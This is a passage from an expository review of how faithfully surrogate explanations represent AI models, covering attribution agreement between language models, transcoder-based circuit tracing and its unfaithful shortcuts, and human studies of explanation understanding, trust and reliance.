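Two models can agree closely on the size of the change while one moves towards "true" and the other towards "false". Much of the agreement on size was also trivial, because deleting an instruction greatly disturbs every model. When the researchers shuffled the values among sentences with the same role and position, r² was still 0.681. On passage sentences alone, agreement on size was 0.599 before the same shuffle and 0.046 after it.

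Attention, which controls how much information a model draws from each earlier word, was the most consistent signal but among the least useful. One model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (median r² of 0.002). It predicted the size of an effect, ignoring direction, somewhat better (r² of about 0.20). Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an "access–validity inversion" because signals that require full access to a model revealed less about what drives its answers than simple deletions did.

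#### Holding the answer fixed

Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes from pooling questions with different answers, rather than from models agreeing on answers for different reasons. Suppose two models each give log-odds of +5 when the answer is true and −5 when it is false, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2. If half the answers are true, r² is 0.74, although the two models' log-odds are related only through the correct answer. Among questions with the same answer, r² is zero.

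Attributions don't get this boost. Each one compares a model with itself on the same question, so the +5 or −5 cancels out. The researchers therefore recalculated both scores on questions with the same correct answer, and then only on those that both models got right:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
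| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows for "true", vanishes for "false", and reverses when both models are right. The reversal calls for some caution because keeping only correct answers removes all log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues offer this comparison as a diagnostic to read alongside the pooled scores.

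The low attribution score is therefore better evidence of different reasons than the gap is. Random variation between runs can't explain the low score, because it would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. The remaining agreement isn't due to chance either. Shuffling attributions among sentences with the same role, in prompts where the models gave the same answers, left an r² of 0.175 overall and 0.017 for passage sentences, compared with an observed 0.404. The models therefore share some of their reasons for an answer, but far from all of them.

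Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs that scored higher on it nearly always scored higher on attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94). Choosing a surrogate from the same family raised median attribution fidelity only slightly, from 0.439 to 0.489.

#### Finding the prompts where a surrogate works

A user can't tell from an average whether to trust the surrogate on a particular prompt. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a warning sign, using Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, the sentence that most influenced Qwen's answer also most influenced GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. In that top third, a sentence chosen at random would have matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and the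 sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time.

Similar differences appeared for five other hosted models and when a Llama model was the surrogate. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help, because a model can be very confident without relying on any one sentence.

The method worked much less well when Qwen answered "false". A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, whereas a false answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. The method also worked badly for finding the causes of errors. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, they shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in Qwen's top third. An auditor would therefore get the least help when the closed model makes a mistake that Qwen does not.

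### Replacement models inside a language model

Researchers with full access to a language model can build a surrogate from the model's own parts. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs in two Anthropic models and left attention in place.

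The replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, contains up to 30 million *features*, of which only about a hundred are active at each word. Many respond to something a person can name, such as being inside an acronym. A feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs + λ × penalty for active features

which is the familiar trade between fidelity and simplicity, applied to the model's parts instead of its final output.

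#### How researchers score agreement

The simplest score is how often the original and replacement models predict the same next token (a word or part of one). With the largest transcoder trained on an 18-layer research model, the two agreed 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only cases where the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest predictions. Small errors also accumulate from layer to layer.

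*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how well a transcoder reproduces each MLP's output) from replacement (how well the whole substitute model matches the original). It measures replacement by the agreement rate and KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models assign to every possible next token.

Agreement can be far higher than 50% on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own experiments. The paper found no circuits of a certain type in that model, and it concludes from the high agreement that a poor replacement was not the reason. This inference is too strong, because a replacement can predict the right token while leaving out steps that the original model uses.

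To explain a model's output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They freeze the attention patterns and add a correction at each layer equal to the transcoder's error on that prompt, so the output matches the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it. The method guarantees the match, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

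What matters instead is how much of the work the corrections do. Ameisen and colleagues draw the active features as a graph, with arrows for their effects on each other, and show the corrections as "error nodes" that influence other nodes but have no explanation of their own. They calculate two scores:

- The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or words instead of errors.
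- The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node.

On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

These graphs are too large to read in full, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. Even the 27-node graph is much harder to read than a short decision tree.

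#### What the graphs leave out

Because the method freezes attention, it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked option B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In a test of a garbled request meant to elicit malware, nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model's behavior may depend on a feature having been switched off.

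A graph may still be wrong about the parts it does explain. To check this, the researchers changed features and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. When they switched one feature off, its influence in the graph predicted the effect on other features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in both the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect, and the differences grew considerably over later layers.

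Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and much worse at predicting their size. A developer who chose a transcoder by agreement rate alone could therefore get a less faithful account of the model's steps.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could reproduce its training data perfectly and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues had shown a similar failure in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small language models on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or grouping similar ones. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on new kinds of input. In some cases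 the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled, and in others it did better than the original.

#### Skipped steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a replacement model can get the original's steps wrong even when it reproduces the original's outputs without error. The researchers set the weights of a tiny two-layer network by hand, so they knew how it worked. The network decided whether exactly one of a and b was true and exactly one of c and d was true. Its first layer checked each pair, and its second combined the results.

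A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features never became active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so the resulting graph showed one step where the network used two. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept both steps.

According to the researchers' longer account on LessWrong, training favours the shortcut because the penalty applies mainly to active features, and letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to it. Writing to four layers with equal strength only doubles the length of the feature's combined output weights, on which the penalty depends, whereas four separate features would incur about four times the penalty of one. Letting one feature write to several layers also makes the graphs easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues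 gave an example in which the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer, but they warned that the shorter paths might not be faithful.

The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody knows their true steps. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's influence on the output came from the first two layers. Both patterns would be expected if the cross-layer transcoders were skipping steps, but they could also arise if the early layers really computed more of what a shared feature can represent.

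One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than true and false. The researchers replied that two different circuits can behave identically even on new inputs, and that a transcoder is meant to reveal how the original network solved the task. The appropriate standard depends on what the explanation is for. A lookup table that is always right is enough to predict a model's answers, but it can't show whether the model calculates them or recalls memorised results.

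## Experiments on what people understand

A fidelity score shows how much a perfect reader could learn from a surrogate. Someone who memorised the lender's income-and-debt surrogate and applied it without error would predict the lender's decisions correctly as often as the surrogate does. Real readers forget conditions, misapply them and fill gaps with guesses, so some researchers test readers as well as models.

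These experiments mainly use *forward simulation*, in which people predict the task model's output for an input. In *counterfactual simulation*, people see one input with its output and explanation, then predict the model's output for an altered version of that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) traces the idea of judging explanations this way to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017).

### Predicting the task model

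Forward simulation is easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, list several flaws in earlier tests:

- LIME displays the surrogate's predicted probability, so participants who see an explanation of the test case can simply read off the answer.
- Without a comparison round that has no explanations, nobody can tell whether people learned from the explanations or from the examples.
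- If the task model is right 80% of the time, a participant who knows the true outcomes scores 80% without understanding the model at all.
- If participants may skip inputs, the test favours narrow rules that rarely apply.

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews and people's incomes. They kept explained cases separate from test cases, measured accuracy before and after participants saw explanations, chose cases so that the model was right on half of them, and required an answer every time. Without explanations, participants predicted the output correctly 62.7% of the time for reviews and 70.7% for incomes.

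| Explanation | Change on film reviews (points) | Change on incomes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |

These figures pool forward and counterfactual tests. Only LIME on the income data clearly helped, although the margins are wide enough that the tests could have missed a useful effect elsewhere. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly. The LIME result is also open to question because the round with explanations always came second. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that people may improve through practice alone.

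*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the income test with a learning algorithm in place of the participants. After 16 examples, the algorithm scored 82.3% without explanations and 94.2% with LIME. That gain of about 12 points is close to the participants' gain, so people may have learned most of what can be learned from LIME with so few examples. The comparison is rough because the algorithm received an explanation of every test case, unlike people in the forward test.

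LIME and Anchors are local, but in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested a global surrogate with a known agreement rate. They trained BERT, a language model, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They then fitted a linear model to BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them.

Participants first guessed how BERT would classify a review. They then edited the review to lower BERT's confidence, which they could see change as they typed. During training, some groups saw highlights on the words that an explanation rated most important. One group also saw the 20 words with the largest surrogate weights for each class. Nobody saw explanations during the test. Each group had about 25 people.

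| Explanation during training | BERT's verdict guessed correctly | Test reviews edited until the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Surrogate's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Surrogate's weights and top words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation reliably improved people's guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. But people who saw the list of top words changed BERT's verdict far more often than those who saw no explanation. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and verdicts without understanding how all the words combine. Predicting a verdict requires adding up the weights of every word in the review, while changing it may only require replacing one or two well-chosen words.

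Higher fidelity would not have solved the problem. Arora and colleagues ran the same test with a linear task model and showed people its weights, an explanation with perfect fidelity. Those participants guessed 54.5% of the model's verdicts correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who saw no explanation.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

Kulesza and colleagues varied how sound or complete an explanation was, which none of the studies above did. They used the music recommender that picked songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, and assigned 17 people to four conditions, with five in the medium condition and four in each of the others.

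| Soundness | Completeness | Account of why the system chose a song | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the real 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One tree fitted to the 100 trees' labels | 10 | Yes | No |
| High | Low | Sample of the real 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low | High | One-feature tree fitted to the same labels | 15 | Yes | Yes |

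Everyone also received a full list of the song features the system could use, such as tempo and loudness. The participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. Each listened to up to eight recommended songs with the explanations on paper, and after every song a researcher asked them why the system had picked it. They then filled out a questionnaire.

The researchers scored each person's mental model, or their picture of how the system worked. They counted correct statements, subtracted incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. For example, it was correct to say that the system combined several features and incorrect to name a feature it didn't use. Two researchers independently coded two of the transcripts and agreed on 83% of the codes. One of them then coded the rest.

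In Kulesza and colleagues' study, people given the soundest and most complete explanations achieved three of the top four scores (the highest was 8.4), and only they correctly described in the questionnaire how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected the most detailed explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best, but most of the medium group scored near the bottom. People given explanations with high soundness and low completeness also did badly, while those given explanations with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average.

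The researchers conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. Two comparisons between conditions isolate one property each. Lowering completeness while soundness stayed high reduced the scores, and so did lowering soundness while completeness stayed high. The claim that completeness matters *more* depends on how much each property was lowered, and no common scale exists for comparing those amounts. Removing ten listeners, a confidence figure and an overview may be a bigger loss than replacing 100 trees with one feature. The overview also described the process that the researchers then asked participants about.

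Some of the evidence against high soundness is weaker than it looks. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the detailed song sheets drew attention away from everything else, because people in the two high-soundness groups consulted the overview 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the low-soundness group. But only one of the two high-soundness groups had an overview. If the average covers both groups, the people who had the overview consulted it about 1.6 times, which shows no sign of distraction. Participants who had the detailed sheets voiced more than twice as many questions and doubts (7.0 each, compared with 3.3), which is a better indication that the sheets were hard to follow.

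People also noticed when an explanation was too simple. The researchers asked participants whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, then added the two answers to get a trust score. The three lowest scores came from the group with the one-feature tree. One member couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing on the sheet but energy never did. The group rightly doubted that its explanations were accurate, but it also doubted that they were complete, although they were among the most complete in the study. Yet the group gave the most positive answers when asked whether learning from the explanations had been worth the effort.

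Each condition had four or five people, so one unusually attentive participant could change how the groups ranked. Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative. They also didn't report how often the simpler trees agreed with the 100 trees, so the experiment doesn't show how low agreement can fall before a surrogate starts to mislead people.

### Explanations with a known share of errors

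Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, set the correctness of explanations at exact levels and tested 200 people. Each participant saw curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The AI labelled a curve A if a certain stretch, 15% of its length, contained an added peak, and B if it contained an added valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't find the right stretch by eye.

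A coloured highlight marked the part of each curve that the AI had supposedly used. In the 100% condition, the highlight covered the correct stretch. In the other conditions, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves and were shown the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more curves, with highlights but without feedback. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

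| Correctness of highlight | Mean accuracy | Difference from 100% condition, in points (95% interval) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | (reference) | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy clearly fell at 70% and 55%. The result at 85% is inconclusive because the interval includes both no loss and a loss of more than 10 points, the smallest loss the researchers had chosen to count as meaningful. Accuracy was 8.1 points lower at 70% than at 85% (interval 1.9 to 14.2).

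Accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55% correctness, and the data rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which additional errors do no more harm. A simpler explanation is that accuracy could hardly drop any lower, because people were already within five points of guessing at 70% correctness. In an easier task, where they started from 95% accuracy, the same errors might have lowered accuracy steadily.

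Participants also fell into two groups that the averages don't show. With fully correct highlights, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%, so errors in the highlights mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the pattern the AI used. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of these other 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to describe it.

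People were poor judges of their own understanding. When the highlights were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although their predictions were hardly better than guesses. Self-ratings correlated somewhat with accuracy when the highlights were fully correct (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but mostly did not when they were less correct.

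This evidence is indirect for surrogates. A highlight shows where to look, but the reader has to work out what the AI does with that part of the curve, while a surrogate supplies the rule and a prediction. The errors also differ. At 85% correctness, every highlight was slightly off, so participants never saw a fully correct one. A surrogate with 85% agreement matches the AI exactly on most inputs, but anyone who applies it faithfully will mispredict the AI on the rest, and those errors are not harmless however rare they are.

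The experiment also used no trained model or explanation method, so the researchers could control correctness precisely. It does show that people can fail to learn a simple rule from explanations that contain no errors. Arora and colleagues found the same with the weights of a linear model.

### Whether fidelity scores predict understanding

Before this experiment, most evidence came from comparing existing explanation methods to see whether those with better scores helped people more. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for three image tasks. Participants studied images shown with a classifier's outputs and highlights from one of six attribution methods, then predicted the classifier's outputs for new images without highlights. In two of the tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so that recognizing the animals would not help participants predict its outputs.

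In the first task, a classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. After 15 examples, people who had seen highlights from the best method, Grad-CAM, were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. Highlights also helped with leaves from two plant families, where the best group was right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the group without highlights. No method helped in the task with two species of fox.

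The researchers scored each method's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's score dropped. These faithfulness scores did not predict which methods helped people. In the two tasks where highlights were useful, some of the least useful methods scored among the best on faithfulness.

Colin and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because a highlight shows which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which feature of that part matters. A highlight on a fox's ears, for example, doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. In support of this, highlights were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. The participants in Baer's study who stayed near chance with perfect highlights may have had the same problem.

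Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people images with a classifier's label, its confidence and sometimes a highlight, and asked them to decide whether the label was right. The correlations between three automatic scores for the highlights and how often people decided correctly ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

This result is little evidence about fidelity, because all three scores measure whether the highlight overlaps a box that a person drew around the object. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful highlight falls outside the box and scores badly. The participants were also judging whether the label was correct, which they could often do by recognising the object themselves.

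Baer and colleagues make three criticisms of such comparisons:

- Explanation methods differ in appearance, detail and complexity as well as correctness, so the cause of any difference between them remains uncertain.
- The differences in score between methods are often small, perhaps too small to affect people.
- In image tasks, people can fall back on what they already know.

The third criticism applies less to Colin and colleagues than to Nguyen and colleagues, because of the misclassified images. Baer and colleagues also say that Colin's participants predicted from the explanations, but the test hid the explanations. The two studies therefore measure different abilities. Colin's participants had to apply a rule they had learned to images shown without explanations, while Baer's could consult a highlight for every curve.

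Colin's result shows that a developer can't choose the most helpful method by its deletion score. It may not show that fidelity is irrelevant to understanding, because a weak correlation can also mean that the score is a bad measure of fidelity. The decision-tree tests by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cast doubt on similar metrics.

Earlier experiments that directly varied the correctness of explanations don't settle the matter either. Baer and colleagues review three, on birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles, in which wrong explanations made people perform worse. These experiments compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones and measured how well people did the task with an AI's help. A participant who lost confidence in the AI would have scored differently even if they understood it just as well.

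### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Even a completely sound explanation can leave people with false beliefs if they draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The task models, a small decision tree and a logistic regression, predicted a person's risk of disease and were simple enough to explain without a surrogate. The explanations were therefore perfectly faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

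Each participant saw four explanations of one kind of model:

- *Feature importance* was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall.
- A *decision surface* was a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied and the others stayed fixed.
- A *counterfactual* was a sentence giving a change that would have turned a high-risk prediction into a low-risk one.
- *Model architecture* was the whole model, as a tree diagram or as equations with a table of weights.

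For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, although the second sounded relevant. For the bar chart, one statement of the second kind was that raising someone's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk. The chart showed how important these features were, but not whether they raised or lowered the prediction.

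| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Model architecture | 50% |

People did worse on the statements that the explanations left open. Counterfactuals had the best result, with 39% correctly answering "cannot infer", not far above the one in three expected from random answers. "Cannot infer" was right for four of the eight statements that each person judged, but on average people chose it less than twice.

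People understood feature importance and the decision surface best and rated them the easiest to understand, but these two explanations were also among those they over-interpreted most. People who did better on statements that an explanation covered did not do significantly better on statements it left unanswered. For feature importance and model architecture, people who over-interpreted the explanation were more confident than those who recognised that the answer was missing.

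Because the four formats differ in content as well as style, the experiment can't show why some lead to more over-interpretation than others. The scoring is most debatable for model architecture, since a person who has the entire model can in principle calculate much that it doesn't show directly.

That format is still the closest to a surrogate, which readers see as a tree or a set of weights. Participants correctly judged only half of the statements about the decision tree, even though it used just three features and they could look at the model while answering. A surrogate's agreement rate does not account for such mistakes by its readers.

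Xuan's participants were filling a gap in the explanation, but Kulesza and colleagues had found the problem even among people who had a complete list of the features the recommender used. Every one of their 17 participants assumed at some point that it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person had read the list several times before asking whether the computer took lyrics into account, and had to read it again to conclude that it probably didn't.

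People with the soundest and most complete explanations made this mistake too, but they were more inclined to believe that nothing important was missing. Their average rating of how often the explanations included every important detail was 18 on a scale from 0 to 21, compared with 13 across all participants.

Beliefs about what a surrogate leaves out can mislead people. Suppose a surrogate lists only high income and low debt as grounds for a loan, but the lender also considers whether the applicant has a guarantor. Someone who reads the explanation may conclude that nothing else counts and never look for a guarantor. Someone who correctly suspects an unlisted factor has no way of knowing which one it is, and may settle on age or postcode instead.

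## Experiments on trust and decisions

A loan officer who receives a model's recommendation has to decide whether to follow it. Like most people outside a laboratory, she rarely has to predict the model's output. An explanation is useful if it helps her recognize the model's mistakes, and harmful if it only makes a bad recommendation more convincing.

Researchers measure these effects in several ways that are easy to confuse. *Stated trust* is what people say about an AI in a questionnaire. *Reliance* is how often they follow its advice. *Decision quality* is how good their final decisions are. Suppose the model judges 80% of applicants correctly. An officer who always follows its advice has 100% reliance and is right 80% of the time. If she could spot half of its mistakes without rejecting any good advice, her reliance would fall to 90% and her accuracy would rise to 90%.

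*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Fidelity and trust

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied a model's accuracy and the fidelity of its explanations separately. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. Each person saw verdicts from one of three classifiers, which labelled 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets correctly. The worst was a copy of the best, trained on reversed labels. The explanations highlighted either the four words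 that most influenced the classifier's verdict or four random words, and some participants saw no highlights.

To check the fidelity of the highlights, the researchers ran each classifier on the highlighted words alone. The faithful highlights reproduced at least 97% of the verdicts on the full tweets. The random ones reproduced 72% to 77%, more than the 50% expected from guessing, so they still carried some information.

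These are the average trust scores from the questionnaires of 286 people:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected stated trust more than fidelity did. Faithful highlights never raised trust, and random ones significantly lowered it for the medium-accuracy classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect an AI to reason as they do, so even a faithful highlight can disappoint them by showing that the AI relies on odd words.

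Faithful highlights also did not increase participants' trust in the worst classifier. This is reassuring, but the classifier's faults were easy to spot because it got nearly every tweet wrong and participants had just labelled the same tweets themselves. A subtle fault in a lending model would be much harder to catch.

Stated trust was highest without highlights, but people's behaviour showed a different pattern. The researchers counted how often people dropped a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the most accurate classifier, people did this in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. They dropped a wrong label for the classifier's correct one in 32% of cases with faithful highlights and 26% with none. Faithful highlights therefore made people a little more willing to accept good advice and far more willing to accept bad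 advice.

These percentages are based on very few decisions. The best classifier made at most one mistake per participant, and each condition had about 32 people, so 36% is roughly 11 people and 6% is two. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

#### Unfaithful explanations that sound sensible

Other studies have mixed results on whether bad explanations lower trust. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which even incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which nonsensical ones lowered it. In Kulesza's music study, the group with the crudest surrogate gave the lowest trust ratings. The results may conflict because some unfaithful explanations are easier to believe than others. For example, people can often tell when a highlight is random.

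In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that sounded plausible but had no connection to any model. They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also read an explanation of each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people in this group followed the AI, but the group reported trusting it more.

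Both results are weak. Only 31 of the 80 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also guessed better before seeing any advice (70% correct against 63%) and had spent longer on its guesses, so its members may have had more reason to keep their own answers. Because nobody saw a faithful explanation, the experiment cannot show whether fidelity would have made a difference.

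*Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney, compared levels of fidelity. The researchers asked 30 people to predict school students' grades with the help of LIME or SHAP explanations. They adjusted the explanations by hand, either to match a ranking of the features that mattered most to the model or to differ from it considerably. In a third condition, participants saw no explanation.

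Stated trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Behaviour-based trust, the researchers' second measure, was higher with either kind of explanation than with none, but did not differ significantly between high-fidelity and low-fidelity explanations. The researchers conclude that people trust faithful and unfaithful explanations alike.

In this study, "behaviour-based trust" is the share of appropriate decisions a person made. Someone who completely trusted a misleading explanation would score badly, so the measure is closer to decision quality than to trust. On that reading, unfaithful explanations surprisingly helped people as much as faithful ones. Participants had the correct ranking of features to work from, which may have let them compensate for a bad explanation. Each person made only two predictions per method and fidelity level, so the experiment could easily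 have missed a real difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning whether an explanation stays about the same when the input changes slightly. People made better decisions with stable explanations than with unstable ones, although their stated trust was about the same. The researchers created the unstable explanations by making the feature weights fluctuate widely, which probably also made the explanations less faithful. Robustness may therefore not be the only cause of the difference in decisions.

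### Fidelity or fit with prior knowledge

People can tell whether an explanation makes sense to them by looking at it, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated the influence of these two qualities by telling people how faithful each explanation was. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, judged image classifiers on three tasks. The doctors had already learned to do one of these, telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, but the students hadn't. The researchers taught only the students to do another, telling male from female monarch butterflies. They taught both groups to do the third, telling two butterfly species apart.

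Each explanation consisted of a highlighted image and a faithfulness score, which was supposedly the local agreement rate of a simple surrogate. The researchers invented both, making the score either very high or very low and highlighting either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image. After each explanation, participants said whether they would recommend the model, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

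The table shows how much the average rating rose when the highlight was relevant instead of irrelevant, and when the score was high instead of low:

| Group and task | Relevant highlight, with high score | Relevant highlight, with low score | High score, with relevant highlight | High score, with irrelevant highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
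| Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on fit with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong, because relevant highlights significantly raised their ratings in every comparison, including those in the third task, where both groups were experts. The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of their four faithfulness effects (the 0.80) was significant, and in the X-ray task, a high faithfulness score raised the doctors' ratings more than the students' when the highlight was relevant.

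Experts have good reason to care which parts of an input a model uses, provided the explanation describes the model. If the fidelity score is very low, a sensible highlight is almost no evidence of how the model works and should hardly affect the rating. Yet the highlight's effect on the doctors' ratings fell only from 1.81 to 1.11 when the score was very low.

Participants in this experiment could consult a score, but people who receive only the explanation have to judge it by how sensible it looks. They can therefore place unwarranted trust in a surrogate that has high agreement but omits what they most need to know.

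### Decisions with correct and incorrect explanations

*Alufaisan and Marusich* found little sign that explanations improve decisions in general.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who decided alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this ability.

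Explanations can help in some cases and harm in others, leaving an average effect near zero. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports an experiment in which explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only the AI's confidence.

#### Bird identification

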